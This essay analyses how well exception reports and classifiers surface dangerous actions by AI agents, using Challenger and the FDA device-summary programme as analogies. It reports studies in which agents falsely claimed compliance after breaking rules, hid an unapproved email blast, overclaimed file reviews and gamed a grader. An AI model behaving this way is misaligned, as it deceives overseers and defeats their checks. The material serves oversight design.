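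Marshall stopped having to report safety problems to Level II around the time O-ring anomalies became common. In the first nine shuttle flights, there had been one O-ring anomaly in the joints between booster segments. From the tenth flight, in early 1984, to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, more than half of the flights had one. In 1982, a Level II manager who received no reports of safety problems from Marshall could take that as some evidence that Marshall knew of none. Two years later, it was no evidence at all, because Marshall no longer had to report them. In terms of the formula, the channel's recall for safety problems had fallen to zero, but an empty report would have looked the same to the manager as before.

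Restoring the old rule might not have been enough. Nobody at Marshall had analysed the trend, although its director of reliability and quality assurance said afterwards that, when assembled properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you." After serious O-ring damage in 1985, Marshall also placed a formal launch constraint on the next six flights, meaning that a safety problem was serious enough to justify not launching. It did not tell Level II about the constraint, although the rules still required it to.

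Some information did reach senior managers. NASA's head of space flight learned of O-ring erosion at a flight readiness review in the summer of 1985. He also heard that a higher test pressure would reduce the erosion, but the Commission thought the higher pressure had probably made it worse. So the reduced reporting rule was one of several failures, and the Commission claimed only that the accident might have been avoided if the whole safety programme had worked.

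NASA returned to the subject after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. *A Silent Safety Program* notes that the board investigating that accident used the Rogers Commission's phrase eight times. The board considered the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme a better model. In that programme, management must do the critical examination itself when nobody offers a dissenting opinion. Someone with an empty exception report can do something similar by reading a random sample of the unflagged actions.

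## Severity tiers and events filed in the wrong one

After March 1983, Marshall still recorded the shuttle's safety problems but no longer had to report them to the managers of the whole programme. A severity tier makes a similar choice about an agent's actions. It is a class of event with its own rule for how and when the human hears of it. A simple scheme has three tiers:

- Immediate notice: the human gets a message while the agent is still working.
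- End-of-run list: the event gets an entry in the exception report.
- Log only: the event stays on file, and the human sees it only by going to look.

Tiers are attractive because some harm gets worse with time. A user who learns within minutes that an agent has published a password can change it before anyone tries it. But the flagging step also has to rate how serious an action is, not just decide whether to report it. If it underrates a severe event, the report stays in a list until the run is over.

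### Three tiers in the running example

The next table gives the chance that each kind of action is filed in each tier. A minor event is a reportable event that is not severe. The log column follows from the 17% miss rate and the 0.4% false-positive rate used earlier. The split between notices and list entries is illustrative.

| What the action really is | Notice | List | Log |
|---|---|---|---|
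| Severe event | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| Minor event | 4% | 79% | 17% |
| Ordinary action | 0.01% | 0.39% | 99.6% |

Multiplying each row by the number of such actions gives the contents of the tiers. A run has on average 0.05 severe events, 4.95 minor ones and 4,995 ordinary actions. Over a hundred runs, that makes:

| | Notices | List entries | Log only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe events | 3 | 1.15 | 0.85 |
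| Minor events | 20 | 391 | 84 |
| Ordinary actions | 50 | 1,948 | 497,502 |
| Total | 73 | 2,340 | 497,587 |
| Severe share | 4% | 1 in about 2,000 | 1 in about 585,000 |

One run therefore produces 0.73 notices and 23.4 list entries. One notice in 24 is about a severe event, compared with one flag in 580 in the report without tiers. At two minutes per check, a reader of the notices spends about 49 minutes for each severe event found, down from 19 hours.

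The severe events in the list become harder to find, because they now make up one entry in about 2,000 and the reader has been told to expect minor events there. Finding one takes about 68 hours of checking.

The scheme can still be worthwhile. Suppose a reader of the untiered report recognises a share d of the severe events in it, and so learns of 0.83 × d of all severe events. If the same person reads only the notices and never opens the list, they learn of 0.60 × d′, where d′ is the share they recognise among the notices. They learn of more severe events from the notices alone if d′ is at least 1.4 times d. That should be easy to achieve when each notice is a single message about a single action, at least while notices remain uncommon.

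Getting no notice is weaker evidence of a run without severe events than getting an empty report. Only 60% of severe events produce a notice, so by the formula for empty reports, a run without a notice has a 2.1% chance of having contained a severe event. That is more than twice the 0.9% chance when an empty report covered all severe flags.

### Fewer false notices or more real ones

If a team thinks one severe event in every 24 notices is too few, it can try to send fewer ordinary actions to the notice tier, or more of the severe events.

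| Change | Notices per 100 runs | Severe events among them | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 3 | 4.1% |
| Halve the notice rate for ordinary actions, to 0.005% | 48 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Send every severe event that the flagging step catches to the notices (83%) | 74 | 4.15 | 5.6% |
| Miss no severe event and send all of them to the notices (100%) | 75 | 5 | 6.7% |

Halving the rate at which ordinary actions produce notices improves precision more than putting every flagged severe event in the right tier. Higher recall would improve precision more only if over 93% of all severe events produced a notice, but at most 83% can, because the flagging step misses 17%.

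Halving the rate of false notices saves the reader 25 notices, or 50 minutes, per hundred runs, but it doesn't reveal any more severe events. Better sorting gets one more severe event per hundred runs to the reader in time, which is worth more than 50 minutes if the reader still opens every notice. Cutting false notices matters most when the reader has begun to ignore notices.

Either improvement would be hard to verify. A test on 10,000 ordinary actions, the size of Anthropic's, would produce an average of one false notice at a rate of 0.01% and half a notice at 0.005%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.005%, a team would need about 60,000 ordinary actions with no false notices. The 60% would be no easier to verify, because at one severe event in twenty runs, collecting 50 would take about a thousand runs, and a result of 30 out of 50 would still leave an interval of 46%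 to 72%.

### Do judges agree on what is severe?

The table assumes that every action has a true severity. The three personas in Turan's labelling exercise sorted actions into safe, needing approval, and blocked, which is close to a choice between three tiers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa compares the agreement that judges reach with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

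A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so the personas were about halfway between the two. Turan reports that the cautious and strict-compliance personas reached 0.71 with each other, while the pragmatic persona reached only 0.42 and 0.47 with the other two. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much risk to accept. A written rule could settle some of that by stating the team's risk tolerance in advance.

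About three quarters of the 125 actions were ambiguous, disguised or misleadingly alarming, so judges would surely agree more often on a random sample of an agent's work. But obviously harmless actions are rarely flagged, so most of the actions that need sorting into tiers are hard cases. Simulated reviewers are also weak evidence of how much people would differ. The majority verdict of the three simulated reviewers matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time.

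In Turan's scheme, changing an action's label from "approval" to "blocked" raises the penalty for letting it through unreviewed from 5 to 50, while a needless review has a penalty of 1. Turan chose these numbers, but any scheme that treats severe events as much worse than minor ones has a similar jump between tiers.

In the running example, the boundary between minor and severe also affects how good the notices appear to be. Suppose a second reader is slightly stricter and counts one minor event in ten as severe. A hundred runs then contain 54.5 severe events instead of five. If the reclassified events produce notices at the usual 4%, only about 5 of the 54.5 do, and recall for severe events drops from 60% to 9%. If they produce notices 20% of the time, which is more plausible for borderline cases, recall is still only 24%. Recall falls even though the agent and the flagging step haven't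 changed, because minor events outnumber severe ones by 99 to 1 and even a small shift in the definition adds far more severe events than there were originally. A claimed recall for severe events therefore means little without the definition of "severe" and examples from both sides of the line.

### What a harm scale can and cannot measure

When Anthropic regraded flagged Claude Code sessions, it defined reference points on its harm scale. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 is damage to a production system, such as deleting rows from its database. A 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. Anthropic rated harm separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This makes sense for an exception report too, since a destructive command that the user ordered may need no entry.

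Examples like these probably help graders agree, but Anthropic does not report how often its grading model would give the same score twice, or how often people would agree with it. The scale also combines the size of the damage with whether anyone can undo it. The published examples do not show whether a small leak, which is permanent, should score higher than a large deletion that may have a backup.

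It would be a mistake to use the shares of sessions with unrequested harm of grade 7 or above, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, as base rates. They describe only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. If the pipeline flags a share q of all sessions, the share of all sessions with serious unrequested harm is

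q × (share among flagged sessions) + (1 − q) × (share among unflagged sessions).

Anthropic publishes only one of the three quantities on the right for each mode. If the pipeline flagged one auto mode session in a hundred, harmful flagged sessions would make up 0.024% of all sessions. If it flagged one in ten thousand, they would make up 0.00024%. Neither figure includes harm in unflagged sessions, which nobody has graded.

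The comparison between the modes has the same problem. Suppose the pipeline flags one manual session in 1,000 and one auto mode session in 300, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer and contain more that looks suspicious. Flagged sessions with serious harm would then make up 0.0063% of manual sessions and 0.008% of auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead of the lower one. This happens whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic found the difference between the modes at every severity level it tested, but this doesn't rule out a reversal, because the same pipeline selected the sessions at every level.

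### The FDA's summary tier for medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices have to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that their products may have caused. Individual reports go into a public database called MAUDE, which doctors and safety analysts search for signs of safety problems. From 1997 to June 2019, according to its *MDR Data Files*, the FDA also ran a lower reporting tier called the Alternative Summary Reporting programme. Manufacturers with an exemption could report certain events in periodic summaries instead of individually.

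The programme began as a way to handle a large volume of reports. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, recalls in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that thousands of reports arrived each month for about 15 reviewers, and many were so alike that reading them one at a time was "mind-numbing". With spreadsheets, the reviewers could look for new problems and for sudden increases in old ones. Shuren, who directed the FDA's device centre when the programme ended, gives the same rationale in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* and counts 108 exemptions over the life of the programme.

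An event had to be well known to qualify for the summaries, and its severity mattered less. The rules excluded deaths, apart from a narrow exception for some heart valves, but allowed serious injuries. In the first nine months of 2018, the programme received more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports, according to KFF Health News, so about four in five reports concerned injuries. The files the FDA later released contain over six million records.

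Surgical staplers are an example of how this affected the public record. Surgeons use them to cut and seal tissue, and a stapler that fails on a large blood vessel can cause massive bleeding. Kessler says staplers were an easy choice for the programme because there were so many malfunctions. After a surgeon, Douglas Kwazneski, saw a stapler lock up during an operation, he searched the public database and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two thirds had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

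For 2016, the public database had 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the summaries. The figure of 84 understates the number of public reports, because manufacturers also filed reports under "staples". Medtronic, whose subsidiary makes staplers, filed about 1,000 of those in 2015. The FDA counted nearly 110,000 reports under both names for 2011 to 2018. More than 56,000 of them had been in the summaries, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*.

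Comparing two FDA counts can show which events were missing from public view. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported the first, which covered individual reports up to March 2018. ECRI's *4 ways to prevent harm from surgical staplers* gives the second, which also included the summaries and ran to the end of 2018.

| Staplers and staples, from 2011 | Individual reports, to March 2018 | Individual and summary reports, to December 2018 |
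|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 366 | 412 |
| Serious injuries | almost 9,000 | 11,181 |
| Malfunctions | over 32,000 | 98,404 |

The comparison is rough because the periods differ by nine months, but the pattern is clear. Someone who read only the individual reports would have seen most of the deaths and serious injuries, but only about a third of the malfunctions. For staplers, the tier mostly worked as its designers intended, though it hid how often the device failed.

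The same fault can be harmless in one surgery and fatal in the next, because severity depends partly on luck, such as which vessel the surgeon was sealing. An agent that deletes the wrong branch does little harm if a colleague has a copy, and the event may rightly count as minor. If the agent makes the same mistake in thirty runs, the thirty list entries together are a warning that a severe event is likely, but each reader sees only one of them.

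The FDA's own reviewers always had the summaries, but surgeons, hospitals and outside analysts did not, and most of them did not know that the summaries existed. Robert Califf, the FDA's deputy commissioner and then its commissioner between 2015 and 2017, said he had never heard of the programme. It is harder to establish whether the tier also slowed the agency down. Staplers for internal use stayed in its lowest risk class, with tongue depressors and bandages, until FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) moved them up one class and required a review before sale.

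The agency had proposed the change in April 2019, a month after the press investigation appeared. Publicity may not have been the cause, because the agency was already analysing the reports when it wrote to doctors the day after the article. According to the 2021 order, the evidence for such a decision has to be publicly available. If that applies to incident reports, the summaries could not have supported a reclassification while they were unpublished.

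Ending an exemption distorted the record in the opposite direction. Medtronic's public reports about staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. Much of the increase probably came from the change in filing, but anyone who took the public count as a measure of safety would have concluded that the product had become eleven times worse. The FDA warns that its reports cannot establish rates of harm, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how often people use each device.

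Manufacturers sometimes put events in the wrong tier as well. The FDA normally made them refile an ineligible event as an individual report, and in some cases it revoked the exemption because the misfiling continued. The FDA does not say how many events this involved. Labels can also be too severe. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined FDA reports on devices that use machine learning and found two labeled "death". In both cases, the death was unrelated to the device, according to the report's text.

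The FDA made two changes that would also work for agents. From 2017, manufacturers in the summary programme also had to file a public companion report with the total number of events. An agent's exception report can likewise include the number of events of each kind that went to the lower tiers, with a running total across runs. The programme that replaced the summaries accepts only malfunctions, so a death or serious injury always needs its own report. An agent's reporting rule can also require individual reports for certain kinds of action, so that they are never only logged.

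### Actions that the report always lists

An always-listed class is a kind of action that gets an entry every time, whether or not the flagging step flags it. Irreversible actions are an obvious candidate. At the 0.8% share that Anthropic found in its autonomy study, they would add 40 lines to the report on a run of 5,000 actions.

In return, the flagging step can no longer drop a severe event of this kind. If every severe event is irreversible, all of them appear in the report, whereas 17% of them used to stay in the log. But each run would average 0.05 severe events among 40 lines, or one in 800 lines. The flagging step would have caught 83% of those events anyway, so listing the whole class adds only 0.0085 severe events per run to the report, or one in about 118 runs. At two minutes per line, the reader would spend about 157 hours for each additional severe event. At ten seconds per line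 it would be about 13 hours, but ten seconds may not be enough to notice that a routine-looking deletion hit the wrong database.

The real number of lines could be higher. Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of all tool calls, including file reads, while the running example counts only examined actions. If half of all calls were exempt steps such as reads, and none of those were irreversible, the share among examined actions would be 1.6%, or 80 lines. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so an agent that writes to customers all day would have a far higher share of irreversible actions. Anthropic also could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

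A narrower class can work better. Let a be the share of actions in the class, g the share of severe events that fall in it, s the average number of severe events per run, and r the flagging step's recall. Then

lines per run = N × a,

severe share of those lines = g × s / (N × a),

severe events that appear in the report = g + (1 − g) × r.

The next table compares all irreversible actions with an illustrative class of two actions per run, such as changes to production databases and access rights.

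| Class | Share of severe events in it | Lines per run | Severe share of lines | Severe events in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All irreversible actions | 100% | 40 | 1 in 800 | 100% |
| All irreversible actions | 50% | 40 | 1 in 1,600 | 91.5% |
| Narrow class | 50% | 2 | 1 in 80 | 91.5% |
| Narrow class | 20% | 2 | 1 in 200 | 86.4% |

The narrow class may cover as many severe events as the broad one, with a twentieth of the reading. Even if it covers only 20% of them, each of its lines is more likely to report a severe event than a line from the broad class at its highest coverage. Nobody has published a value of g for agents, so a team would have to estimate it from its own incidents. The team should not assume that severe events are mostly irreversible, because large but repairable damage also counts as severe.

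With only two lines per run, a person can also review each one before the agent acts, which matters most when the action can't be undone. Forty approval prompts in an overnight run would bring back the waiting that auto mode was meant to end, but two might be acceptable. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

The guarantee holds only for actions that the software recognises as members of the class. A fixed rule can recognise them reliably when the agent has a separate tool for sending email. It does much worse with shell commands, where a script with a harmless name can delete a table. A class defined by harm from a single action also cannot cover harm that builds up over many small steps. If the rule recognises nine members in ten and leaves the tenth to the flagging step, 98.3% of the severe events in the class reach the report. If the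 software instead uses a model to judge whether each action is irreversible, the model can misjudge which actions belong to the class, which brings back the misses that the class was supposed to remove. Auto mode's "hard denies" cover actions that the classifier is never supposed to approve, such as sending secrets outside the company, but they have the same weakness because the classifier still has to recognise those actions.

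## Combining the agent's own disclosures with a separate check

A classifier sometimes fails to recognise a dangerous action, so a developer might also have the agent list the actions the user should know about. The agent has read files and command outputs that auto mode's classifier never receives. The developer can combine the two flagging steps in series or in parallel. In series, the report includes an action only if both steps flag it, which shortens an overlong report but lowers recall. In parallel, a flag from either step is enough, so dangerous actions are less likely to go unreported, but there are more false flags.

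### Requiring both to agree

In series, the second step can only confirm or clear what the first one flagged. If it confirms a share k of the true flags and a share j of the false ones, then

series recall = r × k,

series false-positive rate = f × j,

where r and f are the first step's own rates. Auto mode's two stages work this way, and in Anthropic's test k was 89% and j about 5%. A true flag is therefore about 19 times as likely to survive stage two as a false one, which is how the likelihood ratio rises from 11 to 208.

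These two shares apply only to actions that stage one flagged. We can't assume that stage two alone would flag 5% of all ordinary actions, because it sees only those that already looked dangerous. Both stages also read the same input, so their errors are probably related.

Auto mode benefits from checking in series because its first stage is deliberately loose, but a series check does little for a detector that is already strict. Raghav tested this by requiring a second text check to agree with his probe, keeping the same limit on how many harmless runs could be halted. The best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking runs, while the probe alone caught 10. He recommends sending flags to a reviewer that has different information.

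An agent has different information from the classifier, and its disclosures can safely add entries to a report as long as they can't clear the classifier's flags. If the report listed only actions that the classifier flagged and the agent also disclosed, the agent could remove any entry by not mentioning the action. Anthropic keeps the agent's prose away from the classifier for a similar reason.

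### Accepting a flag from either

Suppose the agent discloses half of its reportable events, an illustrative figure, and the classifier catches 83%. In parallel, an event stays out of the report only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, that happens to 0.17 × 0.5 = 8.5% of events, so recall is 91.5%. With a for the agent's disclosure rate, the formula is

parallel recall = 1 − (1 − r) × (1 − a).

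Without the assumption of independence, it becomes

parallel recall = r + (1 − r) × m,

where m is the share of the classifier's missed events that the agent discloses. Independence means that m equals a, here 50%. If the agent discloses only events that the classifier already catches, m is zero and recall stays at 83%. In the best case, the agent discloses everything the classifier misses and recall is 100%. All three cases are compatible with an agent that discloses half of its reportable events.

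The next table applies this to the running example, assuming that the agent also lists one ordinary action in 1,000 by mistake (an illustrative rate) and that false flags are independent.

| What enters the report | Real entries, independent misses | Real entries, agent discloses only what the classifier catches | False entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's flags | 4.15 | 4.15 | 20 |
| Agent's disclosures | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
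| Only actions that both flag | 2.08 | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| Actions that either flags | 4.58 | 4.15 | 25 |

The figure of 0.02 is too optimistic because an ordinary action that looks alarming may well appear on both lists. In the worst case, all five of the agent's false entries would appear on both.

If the agent and the classifier miss events independently, the parallel report gains 0.43 real entries per run and about five false ones. At two minutes per check, each additional event takes about 25 minutes to find, compared with about 26 hours using the additional flags from stage one. If severe events follow the same rates, the chance that a run with no severe flag contained a severe event falls from 0.9% to about 0.4%. If the only real events the agent discloses are ones the classifier also catches, the reader spends ten more minutes per run without finding any additional events.

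To find out which case applies, a team has to run both steps on the same known events and look only at those the classifier missed. If the agent discloses 50% of events independently of whether the classifier catches them, it should disclose four or five of the nine events that auto mode missed in Anthropic's test. The chance that it would disclose none is 1 in 512, so that result would be strong evidence against independence at 50%. Measuring m to within ten percentage points would take about 96 missed events, or about 565 known events at a 17% miss rate. The team can't collect these events from the classifier's flags or the agent's disclosures, because those leave out the events that both missed.

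### Why both may miss the same events

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier found something in the session that resembled consent, such as the user's earlier approval of one similar action, and did not check whether it covered the action in question. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

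The agent works from the same user messages, so it can make the same mistake. If it takes "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history, it will see the overwrite as part of the job and have no reason to disclose it. Suppose that two thirds of the classifier's misses are consent errors that the agent shares, and that it discloses half of the rest. Then m is 17% and parallel recall is 85.8%, much closer to 83% than to 91.5%. The two-thirds figure is illustrative, because Anthropic says only that consent errors were the majority.

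The agent and the classifier are less likely to miss the same action when the agent knows something the classifier doesn't, such as who owns a job on a cluster. The agent also knows about file edits that skip the classifier. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, auto mode stopped 19% of unauthorised actions. If the agent independently disclosed half of all unauthorised actions, the share stopped or disclosed would rise to about 60%. But many of those actions presumably happened because the agent misjudged what the user had authorised, so independence is doubtful there too.

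The cause of a dangerous action also affects whether the agent will disclose it. Anthropic lists four causes:

- An overeager agent may know that it went further than the user would approve, so this is where disclosure has the best chance.
- An agent that makes an honest mistake, such as taking a colleague's branch for its own, doesn't know that there is anything to disclose.
- An agent under the control of planted instructions may also have instructions to keep quiet. The classifier never reads the planted text, so it may still catch the action.
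- A misaligned agent, one with goals of its own, has a motive to hide what it did. Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice.

Anthropic also tried a classifier that received only the tool calls and not the user's messages. It had the lowest miss rate of the variants tested, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. That fault is serious in a system that blocks actions but would matter less in a report. Because this variant does not receive the user's messages, it cannot wrongly count them as consent, so it might catch more of the main classifier's misses than the agent does, though Anthropic does not publish the variant's false-positive rate.

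### OpenAI's work on confessions

Agents can be trained to disclose more. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a confession when a system message asks for one after its answer. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting that it cheated.

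OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating on a test or breaking an instruction. On average, the probability that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers and not of the bad ones, so it isn't a miss rate. The miss rate would be

unconfessed misbehaviour as a share of all answers / share of answers with misbehaviour.

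If half of the answers broke an instruction, the model would have failed to confess 8.8% of the violations. If one in ten did, it would have failed to confess 44%. Both violation rates are illustrative.

The result also depends on what counts as a confession. In the headline figure, a confession counts if it says that the model did not comply. A follow-up by Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, used a newer training run and sorted confessions into five categories:

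- The confession names an instruction and says that the model broke it through the bad behaviour.
- It mentions the behaviour elsewhere, for example under uncertainties.
- It says that the model is unsure whether the behaviour occurred.
- It does not mention the behaviour.
- It denies the behaviour.

When the model had misbehaved, only a confession in the top category counted as good. An exception report can use a looser standard, because an action listed under uncertainties still reaches the reader. In one test, a high score would prevent the model's deployment, so it had a reason to give wrong answers on purpose. Most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline cases in which the model admitted the wrong answers but not the motive. A reader who saw such an entry would at least know which answers to check.

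Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easiest way for the model to earn the confession reward, since an admission points the judge to a specific fault. OpenAI tested this with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool it by writing the required word count after each sentence, whatever the true count was. The same judge scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all of the model's violations.

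The argument is weaker for a confession that reports no problem, because the judge has no specific fault to check. Verifying "nothing else to report" after 5,000 actions requires reading through them, which the exception report was meant to avoid. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and each confession accounts only for the model's last answer, a much smaller task than accounting for a long run.

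The remaining failures matter most for a parallel report. Almost all occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. The same conditions produce consent errors in a classifier, so a model trained to confess could disclose most of its violations and still add little to the classifier's recall.

### What agents leave out of their final reports

Without such training, agents' final reports are considerably less reliable. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule. For instance, a payment needed two signatures and had one. The people who could approve an exception were away, and in one condition the software kept telling the agent to continue. A language model then classified the final reports from a sample of 178 violations. Added up over the 12 models,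 the results are:

| Final report after a violation | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses the violation, with or without a justification | 67 | 38% |
| Describes the action without calling it a violation | 49 | 28% |
| Falsely claims that the agent complied | 60 | 34% |
| Leaves the violation out | 2 | 1% |

Agents disclosed 38% of violations if only admissions count, and 65% if describing the action is enough. If the agent and the separate check miss violations independently, adding these disclosures would raise recall in the running example to 89% or 94%. The higher figure assumes that a reader notices the violation even when the agent describes it as routine work. Neither disclosure rate applies to agents in general, because the sample includes only violations on tasks where the same model had followed the rule when it wasn't under pressure to continue. Models also differed widely.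 Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed compliance in 12 of 20 cases, and Qwen 3.8 27B in none of 10.

Some false reports concealed effects on people outside the organisation. In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, sending a notification to 6,412 email subscribers. Its final report listed the update as a draft still waiting for approval.

Agents also fail to disclose work they did not do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and to say how they had scoped the review. In 774 of 1,140 runs (68%), the agent left at least one file completely unread. The agent admitted the gap in only 20% of those runs, claimed a complete review in 53%, and did not mention the gap in 27%. Even the most candid model misled the reader in 59% of its incomplete runs.

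A classifier that judges actions one at a time cannot flag an unread file, because not reading a file isn't an action. If a reporting rule covers skipped work, r is zero for those events and parallel recall equals the agent's disclosure rate, which would be 20% here. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

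*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with the logs of 5,115 real sessions of ordinary coding. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the session's actions. Most of these omissions are harmless, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But if an agent mentioned reportable actions at the same 9.4% rate, whether or not the classifier caught them, its report would raise recall only from 83% to 84.6%.

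The agents in these sessions were writing summaries and had not been told to list exceptions, so a direct request should produce more disclosures. The study also found that the more an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it actually did. This is a problem for exception reports because users often need to know about departures from the plan.

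None of these studies reports how often agents disclose the events that a separate classifier missed, so m remains unmeasured. Barak and colleagues came closest to testing a combination when they gave a monitor the model's confession, either alongside its written reasoning or in place of it. Confessions helped on some datasets, but in many cases a monitor with the confession did worse than one with the reasoning. Some of those datasets measured the influence of a hint or a bias rather than wrongdoing, so the results provide little evidence about exception reports.

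### Failing to recognise an event and failing to report it

An agent discloses an event only if it recognises the event as reportable and then reports it. If q is the share of events that it recognises and w is the share of recognised events that it reports, the disclosure rate is

a = q × w.

The same disclosure rate, a, can have very different effects on combined recall. If the agent recognises every event but reports a random half, independently of what the classifier catches, then a and m are both 50% and parallel recall is 91.5%. If it instead recognises only the 83% of events that the classifier catches and reports 60% of those, a is still about 50%, but m is zero and recall stays at 83%.

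In the study by Lee and colleagues, few of the violations happened because the agent failed to recognise the rule. In 87 of the 98 judged violations where the rule was in an internal document, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found that when agents had read that an action was not allowed and took it anyway, 5% to 71% of their reports were false, depending on the model.

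The two failures are not always easy to distinguish. In one of Lee and colleagues' runs, Gemma 4 12B noted that a special payment route was only for re-sending payments that the bank had returned. It still used the route for a payment that lacked a signature, then reported that it had followed the documentation. The agent had the relevant fact, but its report could reflect either concealment or a bad argument that it had accepted.

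The two failures need different remedies. Training for honest confessions can increase w, and OpenAI's results suggest that it does. It does much less for q, because a model that has misunderstood what the user allowed can honestly report that it complied. As w improves, failures of recognition become a larger share of the remaining misses, and these are the ones the classifier is most likely to miss too.

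For a few kinds of action, a developer can avoid relying on the agent's judgement of what counts as a violation by asking it to report every such action. The agent would list each deletion or overwritten history, along with the user's words that it took as permission. If an entry reads "Overwrote the branch's history; permission: 'clean up the PR'", the reader can see the consent error even if the agent and the classifier both missed it. The list would also include every properly authorised action of the same kind, so the request has to stay as narrow as an always-listed class.

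## Measuring what reports leave out

Most of the calculations so far have assumed a recall of 83%, which Anthropic measured on its own events. A team can't calculate the recall of its own flagging step from its exception reports, because the reports don't include the events the step missed. Suppose the reports from 1,000 runs contain 4,150 real events. Those could be 83% of 5,000 events or 19% of about 21,800. The team can still measure precision by checking the flags, since the reports include every false flag.

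Auditors have the same problem with a company's books. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) requires them to start from different records depending on what they are checking. To check whether recorded expenses are genuine, they pick entries from the books and examine the invoices behind them. To check whether any revenue is missing, they pick shipments from an independent source, such as the shipping log, and look for them in the books. For an agent, the independent source is the full log or, better, a record the agent does not write, such as a database's change history.

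Regulatory guidance on drug safety similarly advises against calculating how common a side effect is from the reports that happen to come in after a drug goes on sale, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

### How little 52 cases establish

The estimate of auto mode's miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. If many teams ran such tests and calculated intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. In the running example, recall could therefore be between 70% and 91%, and the chance of a severe event after an empty report could be between 0.5% and 1.6%. Estimating the miss rate to within five percentage points would take about 217 cases, and estimating it to within two would take over 1,300. Anthropic says the set is small because each case requires Claude to attempt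 something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label the attempt.

A larger set would still leave out the overeager actions that nobody refused or flagged. Suppose people notice only half of all overeager actions, and the classifier catches 83% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its true recall is then about 62%, but a test on noticed cases would show 83% however many cases it included. Under the GAO manual, if auditors select items because they look risky, the results apply only to those items and must not be generalised to the rest. One of the manual's examples is an item from an exception report.

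### The rule of three

A test with no misses at all still leaves room for a substantial miss rate. If the flagging step misses a share p of events and the test cases are independent, it catches all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

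p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it for more than 30 patients, when surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the exact formula to plan small trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients who start on the cancer drug cisplatin suffer permanent hearing loss. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none of them loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%, but they cannot conclude that the treatment prevents hearing loss.

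To plan a test, a team chooses the highest rate it would accept, α, and the risk it will take of being wrong, δ. It needs enough cases, m, that a rate of α would produce a perfect result with probability δ at most:

(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, so m ≥ log(δ) / log(1 − α).

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. With both α and δ at 5%, the formula gives 58.4, which rounds up to 59, the number of safe runs that a 5% alarm threshold also requires. The GAO manual uses 58 for the same purpose, which gives 94.9% confidence. The 59 cases can support either of two claims, each with 95% confidence:

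- If 59 runs produce no false flag, at most 5% of such runs produce one.
- If the flagging step catches all of 59 planted test events, its recall for such events is at least 95%.

The claim about runs is useful only for an alarm much stricter than the running example's flagging step.

A good flagging step can easily fail a test that allows no misses. The next table shows how often a step with a true recall of 99% would pass.

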